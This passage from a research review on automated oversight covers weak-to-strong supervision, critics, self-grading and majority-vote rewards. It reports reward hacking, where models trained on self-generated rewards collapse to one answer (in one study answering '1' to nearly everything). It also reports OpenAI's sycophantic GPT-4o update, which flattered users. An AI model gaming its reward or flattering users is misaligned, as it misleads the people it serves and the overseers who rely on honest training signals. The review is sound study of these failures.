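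| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 points |

The last row matters most for automated oversight because it concerns training a reward model, which would then grade a policy. Burns and colleagues did not use their reward model to grade a policy, so they could not say whether a policy would exploit it.

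The remedy for the language tasks, a confidence method, trains the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current best guess, with up to 75% of the weight on the guess. The student can then keep its own answer when it assigns the supervisor's label a low probability. No remedy worked in every case. The confidence method made some students worse when the gap between supervisor and student was narrow, and chains of intermediate models did little for language tasks and nothing for preferences.

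Students with much weaker supervisors also got worse if they trained too long. On the preference task, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, choosing the best checkpoint with gold labels raised PGR by about 15 points over the final checkpoint. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked raised it by only about 5.

### What the measure leaves out

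Training on weak labels can make the large model worse and still produce a high PGR, because PGR doesn't include the model's score before that training. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the large model scores 72 after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 80. The PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6, which looks like a success. But if the large model scored 75 beforehand, the training lowered its score by 3 points. Without that training, the PGR would have been 0.75.

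In the chess experiment, some large students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model without any training on puzzles. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and the larger ones could already solve a fair share of the puzzles. If a supervisor's feedback must improve on the model's score before puzzle training, these supervisors were below the competence threshold, even where their students outscored them.

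Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, replace the supervisor's score in the formula with the untrained student's:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{untrained}}$$

The table compares the two measures on the example above and on three of their students, which trained on randomly chosen weak labels for multiple-choice questions. The PGR column is calculated from their scores.

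| Student | Supervisor | Untrained | Trained on weak labels | Trained on gold labels | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 75 | 72 | 80 | 60% | −60% |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 97% | 87% |

The two OLMo students have nearly the same PGR, but the weak labels raised the smaller one's score by more than four times as many points as the larger one's. The larger one gained less than a point, and an untrained copy of it would already have had a PGR of 81%.

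Still, a supervisor that was right only 43% of the time didn't lower the score of a student that was right 74% of the time. This may be partly because training on almost any labels teaches a pretrained model how to answer multiple-choice questions. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the supervisor, OLMo2-1B, on its own answers, which can't have taught it new facts, its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 49.0%. Training it on gold labels instead raised its accuracy only to 49.6%.

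### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copied every label would be exactly as good as its supervisor. To do better, it has to learn the task from the labels without learning all of their errors. Burns and colleagues argue that this is possible because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicate which task to apply it to.

An experiment with images supports this. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a modern vision model that had learned from unlabelled images. They trained only a final linear layer on AlexNet's labels, and the modern model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on gold labels. It could surpass AlexNet because its representation of the images was better.

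Whether a student also learns its supervisor's errors depends on how easily it can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions with simple linear models, using three kinds of weak labels.

- The supervisor was a model that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student improved little on its supervisor.
- Random flips made the labels equally inaccurate, but unpredictable. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
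- Random flips corrupted the labels from a supervisor of the first kind. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, but did not surpass it.

In the third case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of wrong labels predicts. In a further test on language tasks, the researchers held the error rate constant but changed which questions had errors, for example by putting them all on the longest questions. The students' results varied widely. They quickly learned the errors on long questions, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

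The errors of real small models were hard to copy. Larger students reproduced their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. But this protection disappears if the student can predict the supervisor's labels. When Burns and colleagues added the weak label to each question as an opinion, the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence method, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. Future models may predict human judgments very well, so Burns and colleagues warn that their main results could be too optimistic about human supervision.

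Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) tied the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restate the result and extend it to another measure of error. In its simplest form, it says that

$$E_{\text{student}} \le E_{\text{supervisor}} - D$$

where each E is a mean squared error against the truth and D is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the student still differs from the labels by 0.04 after training, the student's error is at most 0.06.

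The reason is geometric. Training finds the function closest to the labels among those the student can represent. If the truth is one of those functions, moving from the labels to the closest one also moves towards the truth. The argument requires the set of representable functions to be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when only a final linear layer is trained, but generally not when training changes the whole network.

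The guaranteed improvement depends only on the disagreement that remains when the student fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can. A student that guesses at random also disagrees with its supervisor, but does not improve as a result. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label has D = 0, so the theorem guarantees it no improvement. Greater capacity therefore helps if it gives the student a better representation of the task, but hurts if it makes the supervisor's errors easier to fit.

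Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan propose a different theory, based on similarity between examples. According to the summary in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a student can correct a wrong label if it treats similar examples alike and enough of those examples have correct labels. It can learn in the same way to handle cases the supervisor was too unsure to label. This mechanism fails when the supervisor mislabels a whole family of similar examples, because the student then has no correctly labelled neighbours to learn from.

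### Limits set by the supervisor

Yao and colleagues also derived limits that don't require the student to be able to represent the truth. They measure both error and disagreement with the KL divergence, and prove that

$$\left|E_{\text{student}} - E_{\text{supervisor}}\right| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

for some constant C. A student that ends up close to its supervisor must therefore be about equally good. This creates a conflict in training, because training reduces D, while a large improvement is possible only if D stays large. The bound doesn't say whether the student ends up better or worse, and if D stays large it allows either.

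A similar bound covers calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The closer a student stays to a badly calibrated supervisor, the more of the supervisor's miscalibration it must inherit. This matters for later oversight because a badly calibrated model's confidence isn't a reliable guide to which of its labels to trust.

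The researchers tested these ideas on pairs of answers, one more harmful than the other, using small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. More accurate supervisors produced more accurate students. But as training continued and the students copied the labels more closely, their accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. The accuracy of GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, even fell below the 91% of its supervisor, GPT-2-Base. The Pythia students' calibration improved, because their small supervisor was better calibrated than they were.

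Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that the two common ways of using a weak model's labels both leave an error that more data can't remove. The first is to train the strong model directly on the labels. The second is refinement, in which the strong model sees examples labelled by the weak model, writes new labels itself, and is then trained on the new labels.

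One theoretical model of weak supervision assumes that a strong model can answer in several modes, such as a desirable and an undesirable persona, and that alignment changes only how often it uses each. The weak model's labels show the right persona but also contain the weak model's errors, and training directly on them teaches the strong model both. In refinement, the strong model writes new labels using the weak ones as examples. This avoids most of the errors, but the strong model has to infer from imperfect examples which persona is wanted. If it infers the right one 90% of the time, 10% of the new labels come from the other persona, and the strong model learns that mixture however many labels it is trained on.

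Somerstep and colleagues contrast this with an idealized method that does converge on the right answer. It sorts the strong model's answers by persona, uses the weak labels only to identify the desired group, and trains the model on that group. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the student, direct training taught the persona but made the answers less accurate. Refinement kept the answers accurate but only partly taught the persona. The idealized method taught the persona and kept the answers accurate. The researchers doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematics, where the ways of answering are harder to separate.

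An experiment in mathematics compared the two common methods on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the student. Training on weaker models' solutions didn't improve the student's reasoning. Refinement worked better, but not as well as training on solutions from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

Somerstep and colleagues' pessimistic theory and Charikar and colleagues' optimistic one differ mainly in whether the student can represent the supervisor's errors. The first assumes that it can, so a student that fits the labels also learns the errors. In the second, the guaranteed gain comes entirely from errors that the student can't fit. Burns and colleagues' experiments suggest that real students fall somewhere in between, and move towards the pessimistic case as training continues.

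### Training on only some of the labels

Burns and colleagues tried to leave out harmful weak labels by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%, even though the supervisor's confidence was well calibrated.

A drawback of filtering is that the remaining questions are easier. Burns and colleagues isolated this effect by training students only on easy chess puzzles with gold labels. The students improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than the untrained model, or slightly worse. Even training without labelling errors may therefore not help on the questions where a developer most needs it.

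Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off in mathematics. They had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only the questions where one answer came up often enough. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but it reduced the average difficulty of the questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale and the share on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the student perform worse.

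Their solution was to have the partly trained student answer the discarded questions, keep its consistent answers, and train a fresh copy of the large model on both sets. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supervising a 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.2% with all the weak labels to 80.3% with filtering and 81.5% with the extra step. PGR rose from 7% to 120%, which looks like a much larger improvement because the supervisor and the ceiling were less than 6 points apart. Without the second filter, the extra answers did not help at any threshold and usually made the student worse.

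Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead ask whether the student needs the supervisor's label. They used gold labels from a different set of questions to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy on three yes-or-no tasks with GPT-2, a very weak supervisor.

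| Training labels | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the supervisor's own score) | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| All weak labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| All weak labels, with the confidence method | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Selected weak labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Gold labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selection beat ordinary training on all the weak labels by 2.7 to 5.4 points. With a better supervisor, the gain was about 2.5 points. On BoolQ, the confidence method left the student below its supervisor, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of −11%. With selection, the student did not fall below its supervisor, but it was still 21 points short of the gold-label result, so selection only slightly reduces the competence a supervisor needs.

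The method also depends on the student's ability to predict which questions it can answer correctly. Lang and colleagues report mixed results on this ability, although they describe it as generalizing across tasks and difficulties. A predictor trained on science questions had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.79 on BoolQ. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so it would give a developer no basis there for choosing between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

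Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small network, the trust function, to estimate the probability that a supervisor's answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's internal state at the end of the answer. After training it on questions with gold labels, they use it to rank the supervisor's answers to other questions that have no gold labels. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

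The trust function worked well on multiple-choice questions. It learned from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then selected labels on five other benchmarks. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, 98% of the selected labels were correct, although the supervisor answered only 53% of test questions correctly. Training on the selected labels raised OLMo2-13B's accuracy from 73.8% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with gold labels. Randomly chosen labels had raised it by less than a point. Choosing the labels about which the supervisor was most confident gave only 75.1%, consistent with Burns and colleagues' disappointing results. Across eight students, the difference between trusted and gold labels was not statistically significant in five cases. Trusted labels were significantly better in one case and gold labels in two.

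In chess, some students did better with selected weak labels than with gold ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on moves from a supervisor that solved 6.9%, compared with 39.9% after training on gold labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When it trained on gold labels for the puzzles that the trust function had selected, it solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The experiment can't show whether weak labels damage existing ability, because every untrained model scored 0% in this set-up.

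Trust functions still require gold labels from a related task with the same form of answer, and they became less reliable when the form changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Within a task, a small set of gold labels can also determine how strict the filter should be. If n of the checked labels pass the filter and a share r of them are wrong, the true share of wrong labels is at most

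$$r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so keeping errors below 10% requires an observed rate of no more than 4.5%. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' demonstration, a 10% limit left 16% of the weak labels. The formula applies to a filter chosen in advance, and trying many filters on the same gold labels calls for a wider margin.

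### Choosing a supervisor

If the good labels can be separated from the bad, a supervisor's overall accuracy should matter less. A mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues offers some evidence for this. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using answers from three different supervisors as the answer key. The table shows scores on AIME competition problems, on which the untrained student scored 18.9%.

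| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student, random labels | Student, trusted labels | Student, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

The best supervisor was more than four times as accurate as the worst, but their students' scores differed by little more than a point, about as much as the scores of the three students trained on gold labels. Random labels worked almost as well as trusted ones, so the trust function can't be the main reason for the small difference. The supervisor's accuracy may have mattered so little because the training problems were easier for the supervisors than AIME, or because Qwen models can improve even when rewards carry no information.

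Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically why accuracy can be the wrong criterion. They consider a student that makes the best linear fit to the labels with a fixed set of features. The supervisor's mean squared error then has two parts. The student copies the part I that its features can represent and filters out the rest, F. If A is the error that the student would have even with gold labels, then

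$$E_{\text{supervisor}} = I + F, \qquad E_{\text{student}} = I + A$$

so training on the labels improves on the supervisor by F − A. If A is zero, the gain is exactly F, which in this case is also the student's disagreement with the labels, as in Charikar and colleagues' result.

Suppose A is zero and a developer can choose between two supervisors. One has an error of 10, of which the student copies only 1. The other has an error of 5, of which the student copies 4. The less accurate supervisor produces the better student, with an error of 1 instead of 4. A student with different features might do better with the other supervisor. The same problem arises when a developer combines supervisors' labels, because the weights that minimize the combined labels' error can leave the student with arbitrarily many times more error beyond A than the best weights would.

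A developer can't settle the choice with unlabelled data, however much there is. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical questions, supervisors' answers and trained students, where only the unknown true answers differ. In the first, one supervisor has an error of 3.25 and its student has an error of 4.25. In the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. Training on that supervisor's labels therefore makes predictions worse in the first situation and better in the second, but the developer can't observe any difference between the two. Comparing supervisors doesn't help, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but not which errors they share.

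A few gold labels can resolve this. Training a linear student on a mixture of supervisors' labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and mixing the students. A developer can therefore train the students separately and use gold labels only to compare or combine them. The number of gold labels needed doesn't depend on the student's size. It depends on how many ways the students differ, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. These results don't carry over directly to language models whose whole network changes in training, because mixing labels is then no longer equivalent to mixing students. But label accuracy is probably an unreliable guide to student performance for those models too, since Burns and colleagues' students also varied widely when their labels had the same accuracy.

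## Experiments with critics and with models that grade themselves

The supervisors in the previous section wrote answers for a student to learn from. An overseer can also criticize an existing answer so that the policy or a person can correct it. Developers without a separate overseer sometimes have the policy criticize or grade itself.

### How precise a critic must be

Suppose a policy answers a question, a critic comments, and the policy revises its answer. Let a be the policy's accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is then

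$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)r$$

This is higher than a only if revision repairs more answers than it spoils:

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A more accurate policy needs a more precise critic. If the policy is right half the time, revision raises accuracy as long as r, the share of wrong answers it repairs, exceeds s, the share of right answers it spoils. A policy that is 80% accurate gives four right answers for every wrong one, so r has to be more than four times s. If revision repairs 40% of the wrong answers, it has to spoil fewer than 10% of the right ones. At 95% accuracy, with the same repair rate, that limit falls to about 2%.

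A critic can fail this test even with a J well above zero. Suppose it objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives a J of 0.4. Suppose also that revision repairs half of the wrong answers it objects to and spoils half of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers from the 80%-accurate policy, revision repairs 60 and spoils 80, so accuracy falls to 78%. For a policy that is right half the time, the same critic would raise accuracy to 60%. If its errors were random, using its verdicts as rewards in GRPO would push both policies in the right direction. Training a policy to imitate revised answers therefore requires a better critic than using only the critic's verdicts as rewards.

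### Critics that spoil answers and invent bugs

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had language models answer a question, review their answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the gold label, so revision couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. The gain in that version gives a rough estimate of r, and the difference between it and the version without labels gives a rough estimate of s. The last three columns of the table are calculated this way.

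| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with gold labels | Revised, without | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even limit on spoiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% | 44% | 9% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% | 57% | 63% | 18% |
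| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 19% | 7% | 4% |

On arithmetic, GPT-4 corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than GPT-3.5 did and made a smaller share of its right ones wrong. It still lost more accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so its two-point gain with gold labels is only four answers. The common-sense test was multiple choice, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-3.5 to find problems nudged it towards another plausible option.

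These models are long out of date, and later work was more optimistic. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that self-correction works if the model always chooses its most likely words and the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. But Huang and colleagues had tried similar conditions with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with every prompt. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models can recover from errors planted in their reasoning. But a planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one, because the model might not have made it on its own.

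*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained as a separate critic. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

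CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than the contractors. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims, and the researchers could adjust the balance by changing how strongly their search procedure favoured length. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who saw no critique gave answers rated flawless a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore helps find errors that people missed. But most of its objections did not reveal a serious problem, so a policy that acted on all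 of them would mostly change acceptable answers.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting feedback, because repeating the process for each balance of real and invented bugs would have taken too many resources. They therefore don't know which balance is best for training. They also warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases into the labels, which could make the policy worse even if the critic catches more bugs.

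### The gap between judging and producing

Self-grading can only help if a model is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap. The model answers each question many times, grades its own answers and keeps those it grades highly. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. For a model that accepts or rejects each answer to a question, this works out as

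$$\text{gap} = \text{precision} - a = \frac{a(1-a)J}{q}$$

where a is its accuracy on the question and q is the share of answers it accepts. The gap is positive whenever J is.

On mathematics, Song and colleagues found no positive gap for the smallest models with nearly all grading methods, even though these models could solve some of the problems. The minimum size depends on the method, since Qwen2-0.5B gained 3.4 points when it kept only the fifth of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct. Among larger models that reasoned before giving a score, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

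The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one point for Qwen2 models of every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from filtering, perhaps because checking was still too hard for the others. Filtering raised the share of puzzles solved by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 8.8% to about 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing.

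Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers those models had accepted. The gap shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size, and the models' answers became less varied. Some of the first round's gain came only from learning the required answer format.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, used a model's verdicts on its own answers as rewards in reinforcement learning. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%. The version without that training learned with only one of two wordings of the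 grading prompt. This is the most encouraging result for self-grading in training, but the task is hard to solve and easy to check, since checking takes little more than arithmetic.

### Rewards from a majority vote

A model can also grade itself by voting. It answers the same question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. The most common answer is usually better than a single attempt. In a test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of arithmetic problems with one answer and 88.2% with a vote over nine. A debate between copies of the model that used the same number of responses reached 83.0%.

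On a given question, however, the vote is either a perfect verifier or a misleading one. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are correct, 35% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. The vote then rewards all the correct answers and no others. If instead 35% are correct and 40% give the same wrong answer, the vote rewards only that wrong answer.

| | Correct answer is most common | Wrong answer is most common |
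|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 40%, rewarded | 35%, not rewarded |
| Main wrong answer | 35%, not rewarded | 40%, rewarded |
| Other wrong answers | 25%, not rewarded | 25%, not rewarded |
| TPR | 1 | 0 |
| FPR | 0 | 0.62 |
| J | 1 | −0.62 |

A difference of five points in the policy's accuracy thus moves J from its maximum to well below zero. The table assumes enough samples to identify the most common answer reliably. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and the leading wrong answer 35%, a vote over 16 answers picks the correct one about 59% of the time, a vote over 64 about 68%, and a vote over 1,000 about 97%. If a wrong answer leads, a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to chance from the error due to a wrong leading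 answer, and shows that more samples remove only the error due to chance. A model's own answers generally can't show whether its most common answer is wrong.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote strengthens whichever answer is already most common. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove for a simplified policy that this reward leads almost every starting policy to settle on its initially most common answer. Encouraging variety equally for all answers can keep the correct one among the samples, but can't make it the most common. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement with a vote, its top answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three.

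### Early gains

Despite this limitation, majority-vote rewards can produce large gains. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the correct answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 64 times, and the most common answer served as the label for training on 32 of those attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. In several tests, the trained model beat a majority vote of the untrained model's answers. It can do this because the labels improve as its answers improve, and what it learns on one question can help on another.

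Zuo and colleagues note that only 37% of the labels on AIME were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong label still correctly gives zero reward to any wrong answer that doesn't match it, and the model's wrong answers varied widely. But the model was wrong about 87% of the time, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been almost as accurate, at about 87%. Most of the useful training signal probably came from the 37% of questions with correct labels, on which J was 1.

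Part of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9%, with answers averaging 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2%, with answers averaging 624 tokens. The untrained model did no worse on much harder problems, so it probably often failed to finish or to state its answer properly. Learning to finish and state answers properly could also explain a result from He and colleagues, who trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer to each was wrong. The model improved on other problems even though almost all the labels were wrong throughout training.

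*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual questions for three models. Only 0.7% of questions went from wrong to right and stayed right, while 21.6% got worse. The share that got worse ranged from 0.8% of MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B to 53.8% for the weaker Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's average score on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of its declines must have been small. Most of the gains came from models more consistently giving correct answers to questions they could already answer.

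### When self-training collapses

With longer training, the gains often disappear. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems. At first, the model improved about as quickly as it did with gold labels. On the largest and hardest set, DAPO, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance with gold labels, and then collapsed. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because the model's answers to each problem always agree.

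In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which was the share of problems whose correct answer was 1.

When collapse begins varies widely between models and data sets. The table combines results from Shafayat and colleagues and from He and colleagues, and the two groups used training steps of different sizes.

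| Study | Policy | Training problems | When performance or the rewards' accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | Decline began at about step 400–600 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000, easier | After more than two passes through the data |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | About 17,000 | By step 40 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 17,000 | By step 200 |
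| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, most stable settings | About 17,000 | Around step 1,000 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 512 or more | Within 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 32 or 128 | Not within 600 steps |

When He and colleagues tuned the settings of five kinds of self-generated reward, nearly all the runs eventually got worse. They conclude that tuning only delays collapse. Small data sets are an exception, which helps explain why Zuo and colleagues saw stable gains on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

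Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of data set size. Some changes to a model affect its answers to all problems, such as a general preference for answering "1". Training on any problem can strengthen such a preference, whereas the model's answer to a particular problem settles mainly when that problem comes up. With N problems, each gets only a 1/N share of the training, so individual answers settle more slowly as N grows. The shared preference keeps growing at the same rate and has more time to take over. In Ding's model, this happens above a critical number of problems,

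$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, and G is larger when the policy is less certain of its answers. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. If the policy already gives its favourite answer more than about 79% of the time, G is zero and the model predicts no collapse at any size. (That figure is for two possible answers and votes of three.) In a small neural network, removing the shared preference prevented collapse, which supports the mechanism. But predictions made before training were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, so the formula can't yet tell a developer how many problems are safe.

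Wrong labels and constant label updates both contribute to collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply, and that removing the wrong labels kept training stable. Shafayat and colleagues kept the wrong labels but took all labels from a vote among the untrained model's answers and never updated them. Training also stayed stable, and the policy did about as well as with updated labels. Because the labels were fixed, the policy couldn't make them less accurate.

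Keeping the labels fixed is probably the simplest protection, because it requires no gold labels. Shafayat and colleagues also prevented collapse over three passes through the data by training only on the third of problems with the most decisive initial votes. A developer with a small set of gold labels can instead stop training when performance peaks, which happened at nearly the same step on every test in the study.

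Without gold labels, a possible warning sign is a drop in how often the winning answer changes from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues found that this rate rose early in training and then dropped before accuracy fell. While the rate was high, 41.1% of Llama's samples on MATH-500 were correct, compared with 3.3% after it dropped. The rate also drops when a model settles on correct answers, so a drop does not prove that accuracy will fall.

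Other methods add a second source of feedback. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from another version of the question or from a model separate from the current policy, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote. CoVerRL trains a verifier alongside the policy. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, CoVerRL's average score over four mathematics tests was 0.4 to 3.5 points higher than that of plain majority-vote training, depending on the model. Two of those tests have only 30 problems each, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

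## Evidence from commercial model training

Commercial developers train larger models than those in most of these experiments, on many tasks at once and with several sources of feedback. Their reports can show which failures happen at realistic scale. The reports are weaker evidence on how good an overseer must be, because developers rarely publish two runs that differ only in the overseer. Developers also choose what to disclose, and they are more likely to publicly explain a failure that millions of users noticed than one nobody noticed, so we can't infer from the published cases how common such failures are.

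### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a flawed reward used to train a ChatGPT model. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had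 been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

The votes came from people rather than an automated overseer, but a reward built on them has the same weakness. The reward is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also has a systematic error that the policy can exploit on almost any topic by agreeing with the user.

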